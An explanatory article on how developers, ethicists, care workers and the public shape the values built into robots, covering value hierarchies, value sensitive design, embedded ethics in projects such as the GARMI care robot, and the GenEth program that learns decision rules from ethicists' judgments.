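# How expert and stakeholder input shapes the values built into robots and autonomous systems

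## What does it mean to specify a robot's values, and whose views go into it?

Value specification means deciding which values a machine should respect, how those values rank when they conflict, and what each requires the machine to do. It matters most for machines that act among people, such as care robots and self-driving vehicles, because their behaviour affects people's safety, privacy and freedom to run their own lives. Developers do much of this work, but ethicists, nurses, paid carers, users and members of the public also contribute through interviews, group discussions, surveys and written responses to government proposals.

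An invented household case shows what the work involves. Mara, Jonas and Priya share a flat. Mara owns a cleaning robot with an arm that can turn a door handle, and she has set it to clean every room on Tuesdays. One Tuesday morning Jonas's bedroom door is closed. Jonas may be out, asleep after a night shift, or lying ill on the floor. A developer could have programmed the robot in any of these ways:

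- Open the door and clean. Cleanliness and Mara's instruction then come before Jonas's privacy.
- Skip every closed room. Privacy comes before cleanliness, and also before safety if Jonas has collapsed.
- Knock and wait for a yes. Jonas keeps control of his room and may lose his sleep.
- Message Mara for permission. The owner's authority outranks that of the person whose room it is.
- Use a heat sensor to check whether anyone is inside. Jonas sleeps on, but the robot has collected a fact about him that he never agreed to share.

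None of these options is neutral, and neither is switching the robot off. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "value conflict" for a situation like this one, in which every available option compromises some relevant value. A developer who sells a robot that opens every door it can has still ranked the values, even if the developer never thought about bedrooms.

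The ranking is harder to see when a robot runs on a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and picks the next action itself. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten such models on 8,707 household scenes in which each plausible action put a different value first. When not told which value to prioritise, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to put some other value first, they picked a matching action in only 13 to 25% of cases, about as often as random picking would. Most of these models were small, so larger ones may follow such instructions better. Training one of them on the scenes raised its score in these cases from 18% to 78%, which suggests that a robot can learn a ranking once somebody has supplied one. But language models wrote the reactions that determined which value each action served, and the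 researchers asked no residents what they valued.

### From value to behaviour

Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This covers privacy, but also everyday preferences such as morning tea. A norm is more specific than a value and tells someone what to do or avoid in a given setting. A requirement is more specific still, precise enough for a developer to build and a tester to check. Behaviour is what the machine actually does.

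In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a tool for translating values into norms and norms into design requirements. His standard example is a housing system for hens, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts from one of his lectures. The value is animal welfare. One norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space, and the requirements under that norm include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

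For the flat, the value might be privacy, and the norm might be that nobody enters a closed bedroom without the occupant's permission. The requirements would be that the robot knocks, waits thirty seconds, treats silence as a no, and stores no image taken through a bedroom doorway. The resulting behaviour would be that the robot knocks at ten past ten, hears nothing, and goes to clean the kitchen.

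*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) explains that a designer can also move up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for. The thirty-second wait is meant to give Jonas time to answer, and that time is meant to give him control over his room. If nobody can say what a requirement is for, it may be there out of habit.

Specifying "privacy" involves a choice, because people mean different things by the word. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy about personal information. Privacy as secrecy means that others do not know the information, so the robot should record as little as possible. Privacy as control means that Jonas decides what he shares and with whom, so the robot needs settings he can change. Privacy as contextual integrity means that information flows only where the norms of the setting allow. For example, a picture of Jonas's floor might properly go to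 the robot's navigation software but never to Mara's phone. All three concern data, but *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) adds respect for the social norms of sensitive places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and the right to refuse, pause or mute a device, both of which a robot could violate even without a camera.

Norms and values also do different jobs once they are inside a machine. Conduct either complies with a norm or violates it, whereas it can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, put the two together by defining the best action *a* in a situation *s* as

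$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} \, v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

Here *v* scores how well an action promotes a value, and *AR*, the acceptable region, contains the actions the norms allow. A norm against entering closed bedrooms removes "open the door and clean" from *AR*, and *v* then ranks the remaining actions, such as knocking or moving on to the kitchen. Whether *AR* includes actions that no norm mentions is also a choice. If nobody thought to write a norm about heat sensors, the robot may use its heat sensor on Jonas when *AR* includes everything that no norm forbids, but not when *AR* includes only what a norm permits or demands.

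A strict norm can also rule out the best action, for instance when Jonas has collapsed. The legal idea of presumed consent fits such cases. Under presumed consent, someone acts without permission but with good reason to believe that the other person would give it if asked. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies this idea to ordinary robot vacuum cleaners, which already meet people who do not own them and enter rooms that are only temporarily off limits. Presumed consent plausibly covers opening a man's door because he has fallen, but it is hard to argue that it covers opening the door because his carpet is dusty.

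Good requirements do not guarantee good behaviour. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested current models as the controllers of a simulated household robot. In the part of the test where one action affects several people, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted a socially appropriate response in 90% of episodes and completed the episode successfully in 77%. The test's designers gave each episode one right outcome, which they acknowledge simplifies situations that have several. A high score therefore means that a model's behaviour matched values the designers had already specified.

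The hierarchy also helps identify what people disagree about. Van de Poel lists four possibilities, and the flatmates could disagree in any of these ways. Mara may think privacy has nothing to do with vacuuming (a dispute about the value's relevance). She may accept that it does but care more about a clean flat (its relative importance). Jonas may want no images taken at all, while Priya minds only who sees them (the conception of the value). Or the two may agree that privacy means control but differ over whether that requires a knock every time or one weekly setting on a phone (its specification). This last dispute is far easier to settle than the first, but the flatmates could not tell which one they were having if they argued only about "privacy" in general.

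When the values themselves conflict, a designer can weigh them on a common scale, set a minimum that each must reach, look for another adequate specification, or invent something that avoids the conflict. One such invention would be a tag on each bedroom door that the occupant flips to let the robot in.

The hierarchy does not settle whether to build something at all. A member of the lecture audience asked van de Poel whether someone who cares about hens should design a battery cage. He agreed that the question matters morally, but said that his approach does not cover it. The approach also leaves open whether to build a robot that can open bedroom doors.

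### Whose views

"Expert" is a slippery word here, because it covers people with quite different knowledge.

Ethicists are trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics and work on moral questions professionally. They are practised at noticing when a word has two meanings and a design has assumed one of them, but they may well not know how a hospital ward runs at night. The Delft Design for Values Institute borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Designers asked to build privacy into a hospital's patient records might let each member of staff open only certain fields. A philosophical critic could object that if privacy means control over information about oneself, only the patient should have access to the record by default. The institute leaves open which reading is better, and notes that an engineer interested in fundamental questions could have raised the same objection.

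Developers design, build or sell the machine. They know what it can sense, how it fails and what a change would cost. In the flat, only a developer is likely to know whether the heat sensor can distinguish a sleeping man from a radiator. This knowledge doesn't make developers experts on ethics, but in practice many ethical choices fall to them because they write the software.

A domain professional is someone whose job comes to involve the machine, such as a nurse, a paid carer or a therapist. A shared flat has none, but in a care home they matter a great deal. A carer may know which resident closes the door to be left alone and which one then can't find the way out. According to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, consent in such places is rarely a one-time event, because residents' cognition changes, staff rotate and families visit.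 People who work there see these changes firsthand, while an ethicist or a developer may need to be told about them.

Everyone a machine affects is a stakeholder, expert or not. Direct stakeholders use the machine or work with it, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Direct stakeholders know what the machine is like to live with, including workarounds that aren't in the manual. Designers easily forget indirect stakeholders, who know how the machine burdens people who get nothing from it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of patients whose medical records are computerised. Developers often designed these systems around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for the patients' privacy.

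A study that the same researchers describe shows why it is useful to ask indirect stakeholders. A large screen in an office showed live video of a public plaza, as a substitute for a window. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, who did not know they were on screen, were the indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 of the people in the plaza and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about invasion of privacy. Men who had crossed the plaza were more likely to object to some uses of the images than men who had watched the screen, so interviewing only the office workers would have understated the objections. Women's answers did not differ in this way.

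The category of indirect stakeholders has no clear boundary. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs it could include every human being, and they advise giving priority to people whom the design affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The general public is wider still, since it includes people who may never meet the machine but will live under the rules that govern it. Members of the public can say what risks and intrusions they would accept as citizens. Their views hardly matter for a robot that cleans a flat, but they matter more for a self-driving car, which shares the road with people who never chose to have it there.

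### Value sensitive design

The best-known method for bringing stakeholders' values into a design project is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s in the field of human-computer interaction. The design team moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies the stakeholders and the values at stake, and works out what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, it studies people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In the technical investigation, it examines how the machine's features help or hinder a value, and how a different design might do better.

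An early project on web browsers shows how the parts fit together. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer, and in the 1990s browsers accepted them without telling the user. The team began conceptually, by defining five conditions for informed consent online: the site discloses the likely benefits and harms, and the user understands them, is not coerced, is competent to decide, and has a clear chance to say no. Next they compared five years of browser versions with these conditions. Browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default, as they had in 1995. The team then redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, and tested the design with users. These trials led them to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction, because users who are interrupted too often stop reading and click yes or no by rote.

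The lesson also applies in the flat. If a robot asks Jonas for permission at every door, every day, he will eventually start saying yes without listening. Philosophical analysis of consent had not identified that condition, and a survey asking people whether they want to be asked would probably have missed it too.

The method has less evidence behind it than its reputation suggests. Van de Poel finds few good examples of projects that handled several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated, and no good way yet to validate that a finished design embodies the values its makers intended. Critics also object that the method lacks an ethical standard of its own.

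### What people value and what a machine ought to do

Descriptive claims are about what people value, while normative claims are about what ought to be done. A survey can show whether most flatmates want the robot to knock, but it cannot establish on its own that the robot ought to knock.

Friedman and colleagues note that "is" does not imply "ought", and the figures that the cookie project began with illustrate this gap. In a poll from 2000, 88% of internet users wanted websites to get their consent before collecting identifying information. A government report from the same year found that 59% of the sites that collected such information neither told users nor asked them. To conclude from these facts that the sites were doing wrong, one needs a further premise, for instance that people have a right to control information about themselves, or that a company ought to respect what nearly all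 its users want. Those premises may be correct, but they need support from moral argument.

The definition of a value as whatever people consider important should be used with care. Van de Poel observes that some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He concludes that designers cannot accept stakeholders' values uncritically. He does not think designers or their clients should substitute their own values either, and suggests that people examine together which values are supported by good reasons.

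The descriptive work is still necessary. If Jonas ought to have a say over his room, somebody has to find out what he would say, including whether he considers a knock at ten in the morning courtesy or harassment. Rules based on moral argument without such facts tend not to fit the people they are meant for.

Anyone who builds a robot for that flat, a care robot, or a driverless taxi must therefore answer three questions. Which people should they involve in the decision, and how? What do those people's answers show about their values and about what the machine ought to do? And how should developers and public bodies use those answers to change how the machine behaves?

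## How do ethicists take part in designing a robot?

An ethicist can advise a robot project from outside, join the design team, question engineers while they work, or lead a separate research project alongside the engineers'. These arrangements differ in who pays, who can overrule whom, and how much of the machine can still be changed when the ethicist first sees it. If the flatmates' cleaning robot reaches an ethicist with its heat sensor fitted, the ethicist can still object, but the developer has already bought the part and written software that depends on it.

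Joining a project early also has a drawback for ethicists. In *Ethics parallel research*, Jongsma and Bredenoord describe the Collingridge dilemma: early in development a team can still change a technology but can hardly tell how it will affect people, and once the effects are clear the technology is hard to change. They want ethicists to work beside developers from the start and to keep up as the technology changes.

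### Advice from outside

An outside adviser occasionally reads plans, attends a meeting and gives an opinion. The developer usually pays the adviser and is free to ignore the advice. A research ethics committee has more power because it can refuse permission for a study involving people. The university or hospital that runs the committee usually pays for it.

*AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023) draws on expert interviews about assistive technology. Two of the experts brought up ethics committees, and both found the committees' involvement very productive. A technology researcher stressed that developers and ethicists need to trust each other, but thought they should work at different institutes to keep a professional distance. These are only a few people's impressions.

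The main weakness of outside advice is that it often comes too late. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues point out in *Embedded ethics* (2022) that committees often assess medical AI only once it reaches clinical trials, when developers have already finished much of the work. Telling developers to call an ethicist whenever they see a problem does not fix this, because they may not recognize the problem.

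### A seat on the design team

Scholars disagree about who should analyze the ethics of a design. Some want engineers to do it themselves and to get something useful out of it. Others leave it to ethicists, whose reflections may serve other purposes. A 2014 proposal, the "ethicist as designer", combines the two approaches by having a trained ethicist do the analysis but requiring that it result in something engineers can build.

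An ethicist first uncovers the relevant values, then scrutinises them and works towards translating them into technical content. If Mara bought a robot to save time in the flat she shares with Jonas, the ethicist would notice that it also affects his privacy and sleep. The ethicist would then ask what Jonas's privacy consists of, and whether owning the robot gives Mara any authority over his room. The translation might be a line of software that treats a lack of response as a refusal.

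Translating values into design requirements follows the same steps as van de Poel's values hierarchy. He also asks designers to scrutinize the values, which is the step an engineer working from a list of stakeholders' wishes would be most likely to skip.

McLennan and colleagues, a largely Munich-based group that includes the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and the roboticist Sami Haddadin, describe in more detail how such a person would fit into a team. They propose an approach called embedded ethics for medical AI, including robots that deal with patients directly. Ideally, one or more ethicists belong to the team from the first planning meeting to the finished product. If the project can't afford that, an ethicist employed elsewhere regularly joins the development meetings, in person or by video.

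The ethicist attends those meetings each week, identifies ethical issues, looks for earlier discussions of similar ones, and offers the team several defensible ways to proceed. The ethicist must state which ethical theory an argument relies on and why it suits the project. McLennan and colleagues also want ethicists to raise issues without assuming that a technology is the best answer to the need. This leaves room to ask whether to build the technology at all, a question the values hierarchy does not cover. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* adds that embedded researchers should work in the same building as the team when possible, so that they learn its routines and the technical details.

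The proposal leaves open who can overrule whom. A team could follow the model used in hospital ethics, where the ethicist advises and the person in charge decides. The lead developer could then overrule an ethicist who objects to the heat sensor. Alternatively, the team could share decisions more evenly. McLennan and colleagues want the team to settle this at the start and to agree on a procedure for disputes.

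They also say that nobody has determined who would pay. They imagine public money for academic pilots and expect some firms to resist at first, although large technology companies have already hired ethicists. Longer funding is possible in universities. The Center for Neurotechnology included a dedicated ethics team in its research for ten years, according to *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*.

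McLennan and colleagues give reasons to expect that involving ethicists improves designs, but they don't measure whether it does. Their example of success is the ethicist Jeantine Lunshof, who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute attending lab meetings, co-writing papers and helping to draft research protocols. Her example shows that scientists will work with an ethicist for a long time, but McLennan and colleagues don't name any product that her presence changed.

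### Questioning engineers at work

In a method called midstream modulation, the ethicist or social scientist joins a laboratory mainly to ask questions. "Midstream" refers to the period after a funder has approved the research and before regulators deal with its results. Erik Fisher developed the method during a three-year stay in a laboratory. The visitor goes through a decision with a researcher who is making it, and together they record the opportunity that prompted it, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the outcome. Repeating this every week or so brings out reasons the researcher had never put into words.

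Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, tried the method in two university laboratories, one in Delft and one in Tempe, Arizona. For twelve weeks in each, he spent 8 to 12 hours a week with the participating researchers, four in all. Another four gave only interviews, one at the start and one at the end. The study was one of a set of twenty funded by the US National Science Foundation. Schuurbiers had no authority over the research, so the researchers and their supervisors could overrule him by continuing their work.

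Schuurbiers told one group that its members were ignoring safety rules, for example by opening cupboards in contaminated gloves, and this set off a heated argument. A few days later, several people had started wearing their lab coats again, which the regulations alone had not achieved. One researcher also found a calculation error while preparing to explain the work.

The method also aims to get researchers to examine the values behind their work. One researcher had to choose whether to put a human gene or a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He discussed only technical considerations with his supervisors, but he admitted to Schuurbiers that he also had a moral one, that using the human gene would "put a piece of human in a micro-organism". He had already settled on the mouse gene, so the conversation revealed a value but did not change the decision. Schuurbiers says such conversations are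 valuable mostly for the reflection, and less for visible changes. The participants were PhD students in molecular biology, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to people who build robots for paying customers.

For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) spent five months with a Danish project developing an industrial robotic cell, a workstation built around a robot. She followed the cell through conference rooms, workshops, factory floors and lunch rooms, interviewed the people involved, and had them map the cell's parts to learn how each thought about it.

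When Sorenson asked a robotics engineer about ethics, the engineer mimed ticking a box marked "not relevant". Other engineers took ethics to mean physical safety, which regulations already covered, or job losses, which they thought the decision to automate had already settled. In a second round of interviews, Sorenson shared stories of robots that had caused problems for workers, and the engineers began to tell their own. One recalled shipyard workers who sabotaged a welding robot because it took over their best-paid work. Another had automated a small data-entry task for sheet-metal workers. Three years later, the workers were still typing in the numbers by hand because they felt this was where their skill counted.

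The engineers could recognise an ethical problem, but they did not think it was theirs to solve. Software developers pointed to the firms that install robots, those firms pointed to the customer, and one installer pointed to the government. A consultant said, "The man with the money decides." The engineers also believed that the important choices came at the start of a project, but Sorenson watched them continually reopen small ones, even which lights should signal the cell's status to its operators. They always discussed how the cell functioned, never how it affected the operators' working day. Their habit of reopening choices suggests that an ethicist would have chances to influence the design throughout a project, but Sorenson reports no change to the cell as a result of her questions.

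Her study grew out of a master's thesis on one project, so its engineers might have been unusual. A study in Texas makes that less likely. For *Ethics as a rare bird*, Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019) observed an engineering laboratory of about 70 people for three months. Its members constantly discussed their work and helped with one another's problems, yet nobody brought up an ethical issue in 19 recorded interactions. The observer visited only about once a week after the first week and could have missed some ethical discussions. But when the researchers then held structured interviews and a group discussion, people still gave vague answers and tended to assign responsibility to someone else.

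REELER, a three-year EU project that began in 2017 under the anthropologist Cathrine Hasse at Aarhus University, looked for patterns across the whole robot industry. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists 11 case studies of different types of robot, fieldwork in 13 European countries and 160 interviews with robot makers and the people their machines affect. Hasse (2019), in *The multi-variation approach*, concedes that covering so many sites meant less time at each. However, a finding that recurs in very different places is unlikely to be merely local. One such finding was that robot makers of every kind publicly presented their machines as more finished than they were.

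The REELER project's main finding was a gap between those who fund and build robots and those who have to live with them. Designers thought about the intended user and overlooked others. In hospitals, for example, they thought about the patient who would walk in a robotic exoskeleton but not about the nurse who has to strap the patient in. REELER proposed a new profession, the "alignment expert", who would know both social science and technology and would bring the views of overlooked people into a project. The team also developed exercises for robot makers, including one in which they play an older person in a care home.

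A major German technology firm has since adopted the role-play, according to CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life*. Neither CORDIS account names a robot redesigned because of REELER.

### Leading the ethics research on a care robot

The best-documented case of ethics work changing a robot comes from the Technical University of Munich, where engineers are developing GARMI, a humanoid service robot for the care of older people. Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024), in *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*, describe more than four years of work alongside them. Their project, Responsible Robotics, put embedded ethics into practice with a whole team of ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, plus two roboticists from the GARMI group. (The European ACCOMPANY project on a home robot for older people also had ethicists lead research of their own.)

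The Responsible Robotics team met weekly, and the wider group met every quarter. The team also attended the engineers' planning meetings, visited the laboratory, interviewed nurses, and taught a course with the roboticists. The Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation, a public research institute, paid for the work and split the grant equally among the disciplines, so the ethicists didn't depend on the engineers or the lawyers for their salaries. The ethicists decided what to research, but nothing in the account suggests that they could veto a design.

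The ethicists and social scientists had their own funding, which made it easier for them to criticise the roboticists hosting them. When the roboticists met nurses and care workers, they showed them videos, assured them there was nothing to fear, and let them try out a robot arm. The ethicists and social scientists objected that these sessions aimed to make people accept the robot and left little chance to learn from the nurses and care workers. They brought three roboticists and three nursing experts together for a workshop in which the participants built LEGO models of the future of healthcare robotics. Later, members of all four disciplines designed focus groups with care professionals and with members of the public.

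This work led to a specific piece of equipment, in several steps:

- The ethicists had been writing about what responsibility means when a robot is involved. The lawyers pointed out a more urgent matter: if GARMI hurts someone, who has to answer for it?
- Answering that requires a reconstruction of what happened, so the engineers proposed a data recorder, much like an aircraft's.
- The focus groups led the team to see accountability as a relationship among the people concerned, including nurses and older users. These people would need to understand the recording too.
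- The team therefore added a tool that displays the recorded events in a form that non-experts can follow.

Privacy is a reason to record less, since a recorder in a care home collects data about residents. The team limited what the recorder stores. The funder's project page, bidt's *RESPONSIBLE ROBOTICS (RR-AI)*, lists encryption and digital signing among the recorder's protections.

This is evidence that such work can change a design, though the people who did the work also wrote the account, and there was no comparison team. A robotics group with a good lawyer might well have fitted a recorder anyway, but the display for non-experts seems less likely to have been added without the focus groups. It is also hard to tell what the ethicists contributed, because lawyers reframed the problem, engineers proposed the device and social scientists led the focus groups. The case is therefore clearer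 evidence for mixed teams than for ethicists in particular. A recorder helps people find out what went wrong after an accident, but it does not determine how GARMI treats a resident who wants to be left alone.

Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that the literature on such collaborations contains little about their practical effects. They also note that joint work took junior researchers' time away from the specialised research they needed for their doctorates, and that universities do not always reward such work.

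### Ethicists' advice as a checklist

Few technology companies employ trained ethicists, so some researchers have tried to make ethicists' advice available to engineers who have no ethicist to consult. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, built a web tool, the HRI (human-robot interaction) Value Compass. They first extracted values from 43 publications on robots in care, education and the home. Then they invited 14 experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology to review the list in online focus groups. Six agreed, although the paper's description of the two groups accounts for only five.

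Each session lasted about two hours. The ethicists first looked for values in four invented scenarios, such as a robot in elderly care, then discussed the draft list, and finally considered how the setting affects which values matter. They changed the list a good deal, replacing "honour" with "dignity", adding "virtue" to cover a robot's influence on its user's character, and separating agency (being physically able to act on one's choices) from autonomy (making up one's own mind). The final list has eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. These are divided into 26 topics, each a benefit or a risk. Under connectedness, for example, a robot may keep a lonely person company, but it may also give the family an excuse not to visit.

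Abbo and colleagues say that the ethicists "validated" the list, which is a strong word for a discussion among half a dozen European specialists. They acknowledge that children, parents or carers might have produced a different list, and that the literature they drew on is mostly Western. The Compass prompts designers with questions and leaves them to rank the values. GenEth, by contrast, is a program that tells a robot what to do, using a decision rule learned from cases on which ethicists agree.

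In a pilot of the tool, Abbo and colleagues recruited 46 people with experience in human-robot interaction, but 26 dropped out. The remaining 20 each applied the tool to two scenarios, which took 70 minutes on average. They gave it a usability score of 68 out of 100, about average for software, and found the work mentally demanding. Most felt that it had helped. On a five-point scale, they averaged 4.1 on whether it made them consider new aspects of a scenario, but only 2.9 on whether they would use it in future studies. Half of the 20 were bachelor's or master's students. Because nobody did the exercise without the tool for comparison or used it to design a robot, the pilot doesn't show whether the tool improves what people build.

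### Independence, decoration and doing without ethicists

An ethicist paid by a developer has a reason to go easy on it. The usual example is Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on Google's Ethical AI team, who left in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) calls this a firing and McLennan and colleagues call it a departure, but both treat it as a warning about ethics work inside companies. Money isn't the only pressure. Breuer and colleagues cite embedded social scientists who called their relationship with their hosts "deceptive" because they had to avoid raising problems openly.

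Separate funding, as in Munich, removes the financial pressure on the ethicist. Employing the ethicist at another institute also removes some of the social pressure, but the ethicist then has fewer chances to overhear design discussions, such as those about which sensor to use. I expect separate funding combined with regular presence to work best, but no study has compared the arrangements.

Jongsma and Bredenoord want ethicists to play a constructive role rather than a purely critical one. This makes ethicists easier to work with, but those whose job is to help a project along will find it harder to say that nobody should build the machine.

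A related worry is "ethics washing", in which firms use ethicists for show. The Munich team experienced something like this at an automation trade fair, where theirs was the only stand devoted to ethical and social questions and visitors took them to represent "ethics". They accepted the role because it gave them visibility. When they asked company representatives at other stands about ethics, they found that it played only a limited part in business practice.

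McLennan and colleagues suggest that a project publish the issues its ethicists raised, the reasoning behind each decision, and any remaining disagreements. Outsiders could then see, as far as commercial secrecy allows, whether the ethicists had made a difference. McLennan and colleagues add that certification or binding regulation will sometimes be necessary. In TUM's *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development*, Buyx similarly argues that embedded ethics will not make AI ethical without laws and codes of conduct.

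Engineers could perhaps do the ethical work themselves, since they make the decisions and are present every day. Schuurbiers found that researchers often deal with moral questions without calling them that. Some universities now teach ethics inside technical courses, an approach Harvard pioneered. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* describes this approach as a way to build a habit of anticipating problems. McLennan and colleagues welcome such courses but doubt that they can turn most developers into competent ethicists, because applying ethical principles to real cases takes intensive study of its own.

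Codes of conduct seem to help even less. Sorenson cites research in which engineers made the same decisions whether or not they were told to follow a code. Her own engineers reasoned well about workers' interests once she had told them a few stories, which suggests that they lacked a prompt and a mandate more than ability. An ethicist can supply the prompt, but only whoever runs the project can make the operators' welfare part of an engineer's job.

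## Can agreement among ethicists serve as a robot's decision rule?

Ethicists on a design team can only persuade, but a program called GenEth gives them more direct influence over what a robot does. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built the program. For each case, an ethicist enters which of two actions is better and why. The program finds a rule that fits all of these judgments, and a robot can then apply the rule to situations no ethicist has judged.

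Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, argue that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous machines, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. The proposal depends on whether ethicists agree often enough and whether their agreement deserves more weight than other people's.

### How GenEth learns a rule

The GenEth program builds on the work of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as doing good and avoiding harm, each of which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross relied on the judgment of thoughtful people to decide which duty takes priority in each case, and gave no formula for doing so. GenEth tries to derive a formula from such judgments.

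The ethicist first enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then describes cases of it. For each case, the ethicist names the features that matter, such as harm, benefit or respect for a person's autonomy, and gives a whole number for how far each is present or absent. The program infers a duty from each feature, such as a duty to minimise harm. An action scores above zero on a duty if it satisfies the duty and below zero if it violates it. Subtracting one action's score on duty *d* from the other's gives a difference, Δ*d*. The rule has this form:

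$$p(a_1,a_2) \leftarrow (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_m \ge v_{1,m}) \vee \dots \vee (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{n,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_m \ge v_{n,m})$$

Here *p* means that action *a*₁ is ethically preferable to *a*₂, and each bracket is a clause. Action *a*₁ is preferable if at least one clause holds, and a clause holds if every difference in it is at least its minimum, *v*.

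To find the minimums, GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that infers a logical rule from examples and counterexamples. The ethicist's verdicts are the examples, and the program makes a counterexample from each one by swapping the two actions. It starts with minimums so low that the rule accepts everything, then raises them until the rule rejects every counterexample. If the rule also rejects a real verdict, the program adds a clause to cover it. The finished rule is no stricter than it must be to fit the training cases, so it also gives answers for cases outside that set.

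Anderson and Anderson had proved in earlier work that a weighted sum of duties, though simpler than clauses, cannot capture how the duties interact if the weights are fixed. Clauses also make a robot's choices easier to explain, since a developer can trace each clause to the cases behind it.

### A patient refuses medication

Anderson and Anderson work through an eldercare example in an earlier paper, *GENETH* (2013). A robot reminds a patient to take medicine, and the patient refuses. The robot can then notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or notify no one.

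In the opening case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, and the ethicist judges that the robot should notify. Notifying scores +1 on minimising harm and not notifying scores −1, a difference of 2.

In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the robot should not notify. But the only feature entered so far is benefit, and notifying scores better on it, so benefit alone cannot justify this verdict. The program prompts the ethicist for a missing feature, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy. In both this case and the opening one, notifying scores −1 on respect for autonomy and not notifying scores +1.

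The third medicine would bring a considerable benefit by eliminating debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist again chooses notifying. When benefit is scored only from −1 to +1, this case has the same scores as the comfort medicine but the opposite verdict. The program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by widening the benefit scale to −2 to +2.

The table gives the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying.

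| What the medicine does | Ethicist's verdict | Minimise harm | Maximise benefit | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Brings a small benefit | Do not notify | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Brings a considerable benefit | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these cases the program learns that one action is preferable to the other if any of these clauses holds:

- Δharm ≥ 1
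- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

(Δharm is the difference on the duty to *minimise* harm, so a positive number means less harm.)

Suppose a robot applies the rule to the comfort medicine. Notifying fails the harm clause because 0 is less than 1, the benefit clause because 2 is less than 3, and the last clause on autonomy because −2 is less than −1. With the actions swapped, the differences are 0, −2 and +2, and the last clause holds. Not notifying is therefore preferable, so the robot doesn't call the nurse. For the medicine that removes debilitating symptoms, the benefit difference is 4, so the robot calls the nurse.

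In a further case, a patient offered the comfort medicine doesn't respond, and the ethicist wants the robot to notify someone. This contradicts the earlier verdict, so the ethicist adds a feature for interaction. Notifying now scores (0, 1, −1, 1) on harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction, and not notifying scores (0, −1, 1, −1). The difference on interaction is 2, and the program adds a clause that favors any action with Δinteraction ≥ 1. Under the learned rule, silence is a reason for the care-home robot to fetch someone, whereas a considerate robot in the shared flat would take Jonas's silence as a no.

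The prompts for missing features are perhaps the most useful part of the program, because they make an ethicist explain why two similar cases differ. But the program uses only the features that somebody enters. Telling a nurse about a patient's refusal discloses something about the patient, but privacy is not a feature in these cases, so the rule gives it no weight. The harm scale also has no degrees, so the slightest harm outweighs the patient's refusal. An ethicist could correct either problem by entering another case.

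A gap in the cases can do worse damage. In the 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson trained GenEth on six cases about whether an automated system should take control from a driver. The ethicist judged that the system should leave control with a driver who is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and take it from one who is speeding greatly for no evident reason. Under one clause of the learned rule, an action is preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better, regardless of anything else. Under another, an action is preferable if it better prevents imminent harm to people.

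A driver might swerve out of the lane to avoid a child when the automated system would have stayed in it. The lane clause then favours taking control and the harm clause favours leaving the driver alone, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and call the rule's answers to new cases provisional. Adding this situation to the training cases would fix the conflict, but someone would have to anticipate the situation before a car encountered it.

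### Running the rule on a robot

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, describe a prototype that runs on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. To make a choice, the robot calculates the current duty scores for each possible action, ranks the actions with the learned rule, and performs the top-ranked one. If several actions tie for first, it may perform any of them.

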